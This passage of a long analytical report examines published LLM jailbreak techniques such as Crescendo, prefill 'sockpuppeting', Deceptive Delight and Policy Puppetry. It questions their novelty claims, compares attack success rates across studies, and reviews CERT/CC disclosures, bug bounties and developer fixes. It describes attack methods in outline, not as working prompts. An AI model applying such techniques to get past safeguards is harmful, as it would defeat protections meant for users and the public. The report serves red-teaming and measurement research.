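They have since revised the paper. The subtitle now includes "Combining Prefilling with Optimization", and in the abstract they call prefill attacks "well-known" and use "sockpuppetting" only for a hybrid of prefilling and an automated search. They also report that trying three simple variants, and counting a request as a success if any of them works, raises the success rate by up to 38 percentage points over the standard variant. These claims of a new combination and a simple improvement are much easier to defend than the original claim.

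TrendAI credits the technique to Dotsinski and Eustratiadis and cites their paper under its original title, but spells the name "sockpuppeting", with one fewer "t". The paper's revised version describes most of what TrendAI calls sockpuppeting as well-known. TrendAI lists earlier research at the end of its report, but leaves out Vega and colleagues. It includes the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but describes it as a study of simple changes to prompts and doesn't mention that they had used prefilling on Claude two years earlier.

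TrendAI says it tested 11 models, though its table of results has only ten. Three of the ten were out of reach because the service in front of the model rejected the input. The other seven each faced 420 attempts to obtain malicious code or the system prompt:

| Model | Successes in 420 attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 3.3% |
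| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0.5% |

The average over these seven is 4.7%. TrendAI's description of the test is slightly off here too. TrendAI lists 14 variants of the attack, two goals and 30 requests per goal, which would make 840 attempts per model, so there were probably 15 requests per goal.

TrendAI called GPT-4o-mini "at least partially vulnerable" on the basis of two successful attempts. It doesn't explain how it judged the answers, and if one failed attempt in 200 were wrongly counted as a success, a model that had resisted every attempt would still show about two successes. TrendAI also gives no baseline for how the models respond to direct requests. One of its published examples of malicious code is a single line that displays a message box, a standard harmless demonstration that some models might well write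 if asked directly.

The most useful part of TrendAI's report is its comparison of services, which was new because earlier researchers had mostly compared models. OpenAI's own interface rejected the input, for example, while Microsoft's Azure passed it on to OpenAI's models. A company can therefore lose this protection by moving the same model to another service. TrendAI mainly recommends blocking such input at the interface, a defence that Vega and colleagues had described 28 months earlier.

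### Rediscovery and retesting

The table gives a verdict on each technique for each meaning of "new".

| Technique | New weakness? | New combination? | Cheaper? | New measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | No | Partly | Not shown | Yes |
| Skeleton Key | No | A small variation | Not shown | Partly; named models but no rates |
| Deceptive Delight | No | Yes | Probably, compared with Crescendo | Yes |
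| Bad Likert Judge | Possibly | Yes | Not shown | Yes, including filters |
| Policy Puppetry | No | Yes | Not shown | Partly; named models but no rates |
| Echo Chamber | No | Yes | Not shown | Yes, mainly in the later paper |
| Sockpuppeting (TrendAI) | No | A few new variants | No | Yes, across services |

The firms could fairly answer that customers don't care who thought of an attack first. If an old technique still works on a current model, customers need to know, and somebody has to run the test. Unit 42 didn't claim a new technique in its post on DeepSeek, but the post was still useful to companies considering the model.

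Academic researchers also publish such retests. In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine called prefilling a "known vulnerability" in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 23 versions of the attack on 50 open models and found every model vulnerable. On five of the six large recent models they highlight, the best single version succeeded on at least 74% of requests, where a request counted as a success if any of five tries worked.

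The researchers also gave the baseline an unusually fair test. The attack had 115 tries at each request, so they sent each plain request 115 times as well. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the plain requests. A chance of about 1.5% per try would produce that figure if it were the same for every request. Most of the 23 versions of the attack were new, but the study would have been almost as useful without the new ones, because its value lies in its scale and its baseline.

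Russinovich and Eldan discovered Crescendo independently of each other while testing the same model, which suggests that attackers could have found it too. The same would be true of the prefill attack if Li, Hu and colleagues arrived at it without knowing the earlier work, as their reference list suggests.

But none of this requires anyone to present an old attack as new. Doing so hides defences that earlier researchers worked out. It also makes developers look better than they should, because failing to stop a new attack is easier to excuse than failing to stop one that has been public for two years.

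The greatest loss is that readers can't reliably compare results over time. TrendAI reported 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100% for older Claude models, but the two teams used different requests, judges and ways of counting. TrendAI could also have run the earlier team's 50 public requests to show how much of the apparent improvement was real.

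## What independent tests say about the success rates

The firms used different requests, models, judges and numbers of tries, and independent researchers have found that changing these can reverse a ranking of jailbreaks. The headline success rates therefore don't reliably show that Echo Chamber (above 90% in half of its categories) is a better jailbreak than Bad Likert Judge (about 75%), or that Bad Likert Judge is better than Deceptive Delight (65%). Policy Puppetry can't be ranked against them even on headline figures, because its results are a column of "Yes" entries.

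### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate like the survival rate in a medical trial, as an estimate of something more general than the cases tested. What it estimates depends on the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests of interest to the tester, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as the number of tries. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate ("conceptual coherence") and both tests measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity"). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

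The firms' headline results are not directly comparable. Unit 42's 65% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, while a "Yes" from HiddenLayer means at least one success in an unknown number of attempts.

The same mistake appears in academic papers. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older method on the same Llama 2 model. The new method could choose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. A 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 independent tries. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better.

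How much the chance of success varies between requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of 49 settings. About 20% of single responses succeeded at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose a great deal as the responses became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. A request whose chance rises from zero to 2% hardly changes the average, but it will succeed at least once in 49 tries about 63% of the time. Neither the average nor the share of requests with at least one success can therefore be worked out from the other alone.

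Even when the number of tries is equal, a judge that makes different mistakes on different models can make the comparison misleading. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack actually works half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. The measured success rate is still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge misses successes on the first and counts failures as successes on the second.

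*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,389 multi-turn jailbreaks on five models and used two judge models to assess the responses. Which of two models looked safer depended on the judge. Llama Guard put the success rate at 83.3% on a small DeepSeek model and 74.8% on GPT-4.1 mini, while the other judge, an OpenAI model, put it at 26.6% and 80.4%. People who checked a sample agreed with the OpenAI judge on 91% of GPT-4.1 mini's responses but only 13% of the DeepSeek model's. Llama Guard matched their assessments at more similar rates across the two models, but it wrongly counted 60% of the harmless DeepSeek responses as successful jailbreaks.

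*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* gives 20 success rates both as scored by people and as scored by a widely used automated judge. The averages were 11% for the people and 36% for the automated judge, but the automated rate ranged from about two to seven times the human one, so readers can't correct automated rates by dividing them all by the same number.

### Equal budgets and equal judges

*MT-JailBench* is the most useful independent test for the cases in this series because it includes Crescendo. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other institutions ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests and the same four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3. They first gave each attack roughly the budget its inventors had used, up to 50 exchanges with the model, then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. They also compared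 each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had succeeded.

The table shows the average ASR over the four models.

| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot in the Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
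| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first, and Foot in the Door fell from second to fourth. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when the smaller budget ruled out restarts. Foot in the Door lost few successes without the extra tries, but it lost three quarters of them when other judges had to agree. On GPT-5, the smaller budget and the stricter judging rule together cut Foot in the Door's success rate from 71.1% to 7.6% and Chain of Attack's from 81.1% to 11.3%.

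Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming is too small to mean much, and X-Teaming did better on GPT-5. The data are also somewhat noisy. On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored 79.3% with the small budget and 74.2% with the large one. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attack, but with 159 requests the margin of error on such a difference is about ±9 points.

The stricter rule probably understates the true rates in the last column. If each of three judges independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would agree on only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of them. The comparison may also slightly favour Crescendo. Its "own" judge here was a fairly strict one that the Berkeley team had chosen for it, so its success rate had less room to fall than those of attacks that came with a lenient judge. That can't explain the results in the last column, where the same judges scored every attack.

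The results support Microsoft's original measurement. Crescendo's 67.3% success rate on GPT-4o, with the small budget and three judges, is close to the 63.2% average Microsoft reported for GPT-4 on HarmBench requests. The models, judges and budgets differed, so the closeness is partly luck, but nothing here suggests that Microsoft inflated its figures.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, made a similar comparison of 11 attacks that don't rely on a conversation. They counted each attack's calls to the target model, because every attack has to make them and developers can limit or ban accounts that send many harmful requests. On a small Llama model, an automated search called TAP led after five calls, with a success rate of 60.5% against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of the request. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led with 96.0% against 91.5%, so publishing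 only one of these results could make either attack look better.

He and colleagues also found that elaborate attacks often did no better than simple ones. A set of eight hand-written templates had an average success rate of 90.7% over five models, higher than all but one of the automated attacks with 100 calls. DeepInception, which hides requests in fiction much as Deceptive Delight does, averaged 24.1%, but its rate was 56.5% on the small Llama model, 3.5% on a larger Llama model and zero on the larger gpt-oss model. An average over Unit 42's unnamed models could conceal similar differences.

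The rates after 100 calls may be too high, because false positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses and the attacker stops at the first "success". An attack that failed all 100 times would still be counted as successful about 63% of the time. For this comparison, He and colleagues relied on a single judge, a newer version of Llama Guard. The ranking of the attacks after a few calls is therefore more reliable evidence than the near-perfect scores after many.

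### Extra turns or extra tries

Most of the named techniques are multi-turn attacks. The firms suggest that the conversation itself gradually makes the model less likely to refuse, but a simpler explanation is that a longer conversation gives the attacker more attempts.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. This looks like strong evidence for conversations. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once with probability

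1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 88%.

The 88% is an upper limit, because repeated attempts help less when some requests are much harder than others. The conversation may therefore have raised the success rate, but the 51-point gap doesn't show by how much.

The same calculation applies to Cisco's figures for newer models. About ten independent single messages could match the multi-turn success rate of 24.7% on GPT-5.4, and about seven could match the 73.4% rate on Gemini 3 Pro. A fair test would give the single-message attacker as many messages as the multi-turn attacker.

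Other researchers have tested whether the conversation is necessary once an attacker has found one that works. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and put the attacker's side of each into one message. They did this in three fixed formats and tried the results on four models. Their abstract claims that the single messages beat the conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, but that figure compares the best of three formats with a single run of the conversation. The averages over the four models show the effect of this choice:

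| Version | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Original conversation, one try | 76.8% |
| Single message, average of the three formats | 78.5% |
| Single message, best of the three formats | 87.8% |

On equal terms, the single messages did about as well as the conversations, and nearly all of the claimed gain came from having three tries. The conversations may have produced slightly more harmful answers. About 25% of their responses received the highest possible harmfulness score, compared with about 20% for the average single message.

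Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful automated attacks, removed the earliest messages and ran the rest again without rewriting them. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. In two-message attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the early messages to find out what to ask later. This fits the results of Ha and colleagues, who also started from completed conversations, in their case ones that people had worked out.

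If conversations help mainly in the search for a good message, an attacker who can practise beforehand should hardly need them. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) somewhat supports this. The researchers trained one attacking model to use a single message and another to use up to three, against an AI agent with access to tools. On the hardest tasks, the best success rate during training was 73.1% for the single-message model and 77.4% for the other. In *ADVERSA*, which included only 15 conversations, three of the four successful jailbreaks came in the first round.

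There is also evidence that multiple turns help an attack in ways that repeated attempts don't. The clearest evidence comes from models trained mainly against single-message attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that a judge model rated 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the model with circuit breakers as successful, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks in earlier tests. The requests and judges differed, and Crescendo could retry up to ten times, but at 3.8% per try, it would take about 20 independent tries to reach 54.2%. The circuit breakers were probably worse at detecting harm in a conversation than in a single message.

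An older comparison shows that averages can hide this kind of difference. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the same attacks had similar average success rates in both formats, 21.0% as single messages and 24.1% as conversations, but the results varied by model. On Claude 3 Opus, 8.3% of the successful attacks worked only as single messages and 41.7% only as conversations, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed the second group. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as single messages and none worked only as conversations.

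The benefit of extra turns also varies between techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) describes tests in which attackers tried to get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. At three of the difficulty levels, attacks that used forged data succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. All other attacks combined succeeded 9 times in about 36,000 single-turn attempts and 18 times in about 34,000 multi-turn attempts. Most of the 112 successes came from one technique in a single group of sessions. Payment agents are a special case, but a large average benefit from extra turns in other tests could easily come from one technique too.

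Song and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that conversations work better than single messages. They found that the advantage grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category of request. However, they built their collection by keeping the conversations that worked, while a different program wrote the single messages, which had not passed the same selection.

Together, these tests suggest that extra tries explain much of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks, and that the rest depends on the model. Using several turns doesn't by itself make a technique dangerous, but developers still need to test their models with conversations, since some models that resist single messages well fail over several turns.

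### The named techniques in other hands

Crescendo is the only technique in this series that outsiders have measured on a wide range of models. *MT-JailBench* tried it on 21, with a limited budget and one judge. These are some of the results, with X-Teaming for comparison:

| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
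| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |

Two years after Microsoft published it, Crescendo still worked on all of these models, though much less often on the best-defended ones. The figures also contradict the 2026 paper on intention deception, which introduced a rival attack and reported that earlier multi-turn attacks almost entirely failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who tested only X-Teaming on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have concluded that it was nearly immune to multi-turn attacks.

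The other techniques have had much less independent testing. Policy Puppetry did poorly when Chen and colleagues used its published template on OpenAI's open models. NeuralTrust's own paper remains the best evidence on Echo Chamber. Nobody outside Unit 42 appears to have published a success rate for Deceptive Delight, and the only outside test of Bad Likert Judge is Techopedia's quick trial on three chatbots, so Unit 42's figures for both techniques remain unconfirmed.

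More recent tests use other multi-turn attacks. Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming for five turns on several models from 2026. It succeeded on 46.5% of requests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 80.5% for the older Llama 3.3 70B. When they continued the failed conversations for five more turns, the rates for the three newer models rose to 54.7%, 34.0% and 22.0%.

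These newer models resist this attack better, but the rates don't measure their resistance to jailbreaks in general. FAR.AI's jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time on V4-Pro, a close relative of V4.1-Flash. Later versions are also not always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that a single persuasive message worked in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The study counted an attempt as a success only if four of five judges agreed.

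### What a disclosure needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring before they report a rate, and Nguyen and colleagues give more detailed advice on reporting. Based on their recommendations and the problems in the firms' disclosures, a usable success rate needs the following information, none of which requires a firm to publish a working prompt:

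- the models and their exact versions, with the settings used and whether content filters were on
- the number of requests, how the firm chose them, and the results for each kind of request
- what counted as a success, including any threshold
- who or what judged the responses, and how often the judge agreed with people on responses from this attack, separately for each model
- the maximum number of messages, retries and fresh starts for each request
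- whether the rate is a share of attempts or of requests with at least one success, and preferably how it grows with the number of tries
- a baseline in which the plain requests got as many tries as the attack
- the numbers of successes and attempts behind each percentage, with a margin of error that allows for repeated use of the same requests
- the results for every version of the attack that the firm tried, as Maple and colleagues recommend, and not only for the best one

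## How model developers responded

The firms differed in whom they say they told about the jailbreaks. Microsoft says it informed the affected developers about Skeleton Key before publication, as it had with Crescendo. The Echo Chamber paper says that NeuralTrust's researchers also notified developers. Unit 42's post on Bad Likert Judge says that Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, as it had after the Deceptive Delight test, but doesn't mention telling the developers of the six models.

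### Who belongs to the Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit organisation of cybersecurity companies. It says its members use an automated platform to share threat intelligence, which they can pass on to their customers almost immediately, and that they can also give each other early warning of research findings.

Brandefense, a security company, joined the Cyber Threat Alliance seven months before the Deceptive Delight post. Its announcement (Brandefense, 2024) lists 33 founders and members of the alliance, including Cisco, Fortinet and Sophos, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek. Nobody from those seven companies is on the alliance's 2026 board either (Cyber Threat Alliance, *Board of Directors*). One of the board's nine members is a senior director at Unit 42.

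Other security firms can use what Unit 42 shares to update the filters they sell, which helps their customers but doesn't inform the developers who train the models. Unit 42 may have contacted those developers privately without mentioning it. If it didn't, leaving the models unnamed prevented both the developers and the public from knowing which models the results described. The developer of Model 6, which answered 59% of harmful requests without any jailbreak, could not have recognised its own product in Unit 42's charts.

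### Time Bandit and Inception

CERT/CC, the American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, has published notes on jailbreaks that record when it notified each developer and what the developer replied. CERT/CC credits individual researchers in these notes rather than security firms, but the notes show how developers respond when a jailbreak is reported through a channel built for software vulnerabilities.

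CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that exploits the model's confusion about historical periods. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. When CERT/CC tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT several times in a row removed the prompt for violating usage policies but still answered it. A filter had evidently flagged the prompt without blocking the response.

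CERT/CC states that OpenAI has mitigated the problem. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who expressed thanks for the report and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks, but didn't say what OpenAI had changed. In *ChatGPT*, heise online reports that OpenAI apparently ignored the problem for a long time. Researchers often give software makers a few months, so 45 days would hardly count as long, and heise online may be referring to attempts to report the jailbreak before CERT/CC became involved.

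The form at the bottom of the same note lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and records that CERT/CC has received no statement from the company. An empty entry in such a form therefore doesn't prove that a developer stayed silent.

The forms for developers' responses in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* are mostly empty. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025, a day after HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry. It describes two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One, called "Inception", places a fictional scenario inside another, much as DeepInception did in 2023, so the weakness was probably not new. CERT/CC lists eight products affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The other, unnamed jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI.

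| Company | Date of notice (2025) | Days until publication | Status for Inception | Statement in the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Mistral | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
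| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on both lists of affected products. CERT/CC doesn't explain this, or why X had only 17 days.

DeepSeek wrote that the system prompt and "internal parameters" in the example it received were hallucinations, not leaked information. It therefore considered the technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

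The text of CERT/CC's note on Inception lists DeepSeek among the affected products, but the form marks DeepSeek as "not affected". DeepSeek's reply doesn't dispute that the jailbreak worked, so "not affected" most likely means that DeepSeek saw no vulnerability of the kind CERT/CC normally handles. A customer who looked only at the form could easily conclude that DeepSeek's chatbot had resisted the attack.

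CERT/CC also writes that various affected developers had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the only statement in the note is DeepSeek's, which describes no such change. Others may have replied outside the form, as OpenAI apparently did over Time Bandit. CERT/CC doesn't say which companies changed their services or how, so the note is little help in determining whether a particular chatbot is still vulnerable.

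Dave Kuszmar reported both Time Bandit and Inception. CERT/CC told OpenAI about Inception five weeks after announcing that OpenAI had mitigated Time Bandit. OpenAI's changes were probably specific to Time Bandit, although Kuszmar may have found Inception before CERT/CC told OpenAI about it.

### Why most bounties exclude jailbreaks

The forms may be empty partly because most developers treat jailbreaks as a matter for their safety teams and exclude them from their security vulnerability programmes.

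OpenAI and Google both excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023 with set amounts for each vulnerability, as Pringle (2023) reported in Fortune. A copy of The Verge's report gives the range as $200 to $20,000 and notes that jailbreaks earned nothing. OpenAI argued that a model's safety problems don't fit well in a bounty programme because they are not individual bugs. Google gave a similar reason when it announced a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google didn't believe a reward programme was the right way to deal with jailbreaks, but still encouraged researchers to report them.

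This argument has some merit. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If jailbreaks qualified, someone would have to decide whether two differently worded ones were the same flaw, and under a strict reading nearly every jailbreak since 2023 would be a duplicate.

These are the most recent terms for four companies:

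| Company | Does the public bounty pay for an ordinary jailbreak? | Other arrangements | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, up to $50,000 | March and July 2026 |
| Anthropic | No | An e-mail address for jailbreaks; a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks | May and June 2026 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not usually | | May 2026 |
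| Google | No | Encourages reports without a reward | October 2025 |

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It also excludes jailbreaks, and lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results that don't qualify. But OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Some reports might therefore overcome the 2023 objection that jailbreaks are not individual bugs.

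OpenAI's new bounty covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. If the same threshold applied to jailbreaks, Deceptive Delight would meet it with a 65% success rate, but the 45% reported in the Echo Chamber paper would be too low. Both rates depend heavily on which requests were tested and which judge scored the responses, so OpenAI would have to specify a test for the threshold to be meaningful.

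Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injection against Copilot unless it affects the security of someone other than the attacker. Ordinary jailbreaks, which Microsoft also calls "direct prompt injection", therefore don't usually qualify, because the person who gets the harmful answer is the one who asked for it. Microsoft doesn't usually pay for attempts to extract the system prompt either. For flaws that do qualify, the attack must work on the latest version of the product, and Microsoft asks for a conversation identifier. Few of the named disclosures include even the exact model version.

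In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to e-mail enough detail for the company to replicate them. It also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or any third party until it confirms in writing that they may. Researchers are still free to report similar flaws in other companies' services, so someone with a transferable jailbreak can warn several developers at once.

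It is unclear whether these disclosure rules apply to jailbreaks, because the programme they belong to excludes jailbreaks. If they do apply, a firm would break the rules by sharing a jailbreak of Claude with the Cyber Threat Alliance before hearing back from Anthropic.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Some developers pay for jailbreaks that are both universal and dangerous. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released, in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that a flaw had to be repeatable and consistently produce a variety of harmful outputs. The maximum had risen to $25,000 by May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

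In July 2026, OpenAI turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Only GPT-5.6 has been in scope since 27 July, though OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which presumably prevents them from naming and publishing the jailbreak.

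These programmes set a much higher bar than the named disclosures. Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), one prompt had to get answers to all five test questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. Suppose a technique has the same independent chance q of success on each question. It then passes on a single run through the questions with probability

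q^5.

At Deceptive Delight's average success rate of 64.6% per question, the chance of succeeding on all five questions is about 11%. A technique would need a rate of about 87% per question to have an even chance. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier, stricter Anthropic bounty, in which 183 active participants had to obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. At 64.6% per question, the chance of succeeding on all ten is about 1%.

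Participants could practise and try again, so these are not their real odds of winning. But the calculation shows why a technique with a high average success rate might earn nothing in such a programme. The programme also gives HiddenLayer and other firms that claim a universal bypass an easy way to support the claim, if they accept the secrecy.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic announced another programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The announcement doesn't mention payment. In July, Anthropic released its draft severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools is rated CJS-0, even if it works every time.

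Most of the published results from the named techniques would probably rank low on this scale or fall outside it. Hateful messages are not a cybersecurity matter, and the attack script from DeepSeek's model that Unit 42 called "semi-rudimentary" would hardly help an expert. Anthropic also says it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, because it publishes these prompts itself. For Claude, Anthropic therefore doesn't regard system prompt leakage, one of the eight categories in Unit 42's Bad Likert Judge test, as a failure.

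A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, so a firm that publishes a working template can raise the severity of its own finding.

### Blocking, retraining and classifiers

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by blocking inputs that resemble the known attack, retraining the model to refuse, or using a separate classifier to detect harmful content regardless of the technique that produced it.

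Blocking a known pattern is the quickest of these responses, but an attacker may get around it by changing the wording. Microsoft's use of its Prompt Shields filter against Skeleton Key is the clearest public example of a named disclosure leading to a specific block, though Microsoft had discovered that jailbreak itself.

A later success with the same technique doesn't necessarily mean that the developer did nothing. Two months after announcing Echo Chamber, NeuralTrust jailbroke a GPT-5 model by combining the technique with storytelling. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the case as *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). OpenAI might have blocked the original version by then, with the added story getting past the block, or it might not have reacted at all. One successful attempt with a changed technique isn't enough to tell which happened.

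Retraining changes the model itself, so it still works on services with no filter. However, it takes longer, and it can't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Outsiders also find it hard to connect retraining with a particular report. In the *MT-JailBench* comparison, Crescendo succeeded far less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, but the success rate of X-Teaming, a different multi-turn attack, fell almost as far. A general improvement in safety training or filtering would explain both drops without a specific response to Microsoft's disclosure of Crescendo.

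Separate classifiers can stop a technique before anyone has reported it, if its output looks harmful. Filters had a large effect on Bad Likert Judge, for example. The main disadvantage of classifiers is that they also block harmless requests. They can also flag a prompt without preventing the answer, as happened with Time Bandit.

An outsider could often tell how a developer had fixed a jailbreak by running the original attack, a reworded version, and an unrelated jailbreak with the same harmful request. If only the original fails, the developer has probably blocked a pattern. If all three fail in the product but work on the same model without filters, a classifier is probably blocking them. If all three also fail without filters, the model itself has probably changed. The outsider would also need results from before the fix, because the model may have resisted some of the attacks all along.

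### The Fable 5 classifier

The best-documented link between a reported jailbreak and a fix dates from June 2026 and didn't involve a named disclosure. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, it says, it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time.

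Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

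This fix combines two of the approaches, since Anthropic trained a separate classifier on one reported behaviour. The 99% applies only to "the specific technique" in the report. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on or whether they included reworded versions of the attack. It says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

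Anthropic says the jailbreak was not very dangerous. By its account, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model in its comparison, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique bypassed the block only for requests within that margin. On this evidence, the speed of the response had more to do with the export controls than with the severity of the jailbreak.

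Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior administration official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic's post doesn't describe what the company did about the Amazon report before the controls took effect, so it doesn't show whether that criticism was fair.

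## Why security firms name and publicise jailbreaks

Security firms were giving software flaws names and logos ten years before Unit 42 announced Deceptive Delight. In April 2014, Codenomicon announced a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software used by millions of websites. Attackers could use the flaw to steal private data. The firm named it Heartbleed and gave it a professionally designed logo and a website. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) describes the launch as a landmark in how security firms market themselves, but adds that Heartbleed deserved a campaign if any flaw did.

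The custom spread quickly. Later in 2014 a researcher joked on Twitter that a newly discovered flaw in Bash, a Unix program, wouldn't be big until it had a logo. Another researcher supplied a logo and the name Shellshock, which stuck. In 2016 the discoverer of a flaw called Badlock promoted it with a complete marketing campaign. According to the software company Red Hat, the flaw was much less serious than the campaign suggested, and the backlash was quick.

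### Whether names get flaws fixed

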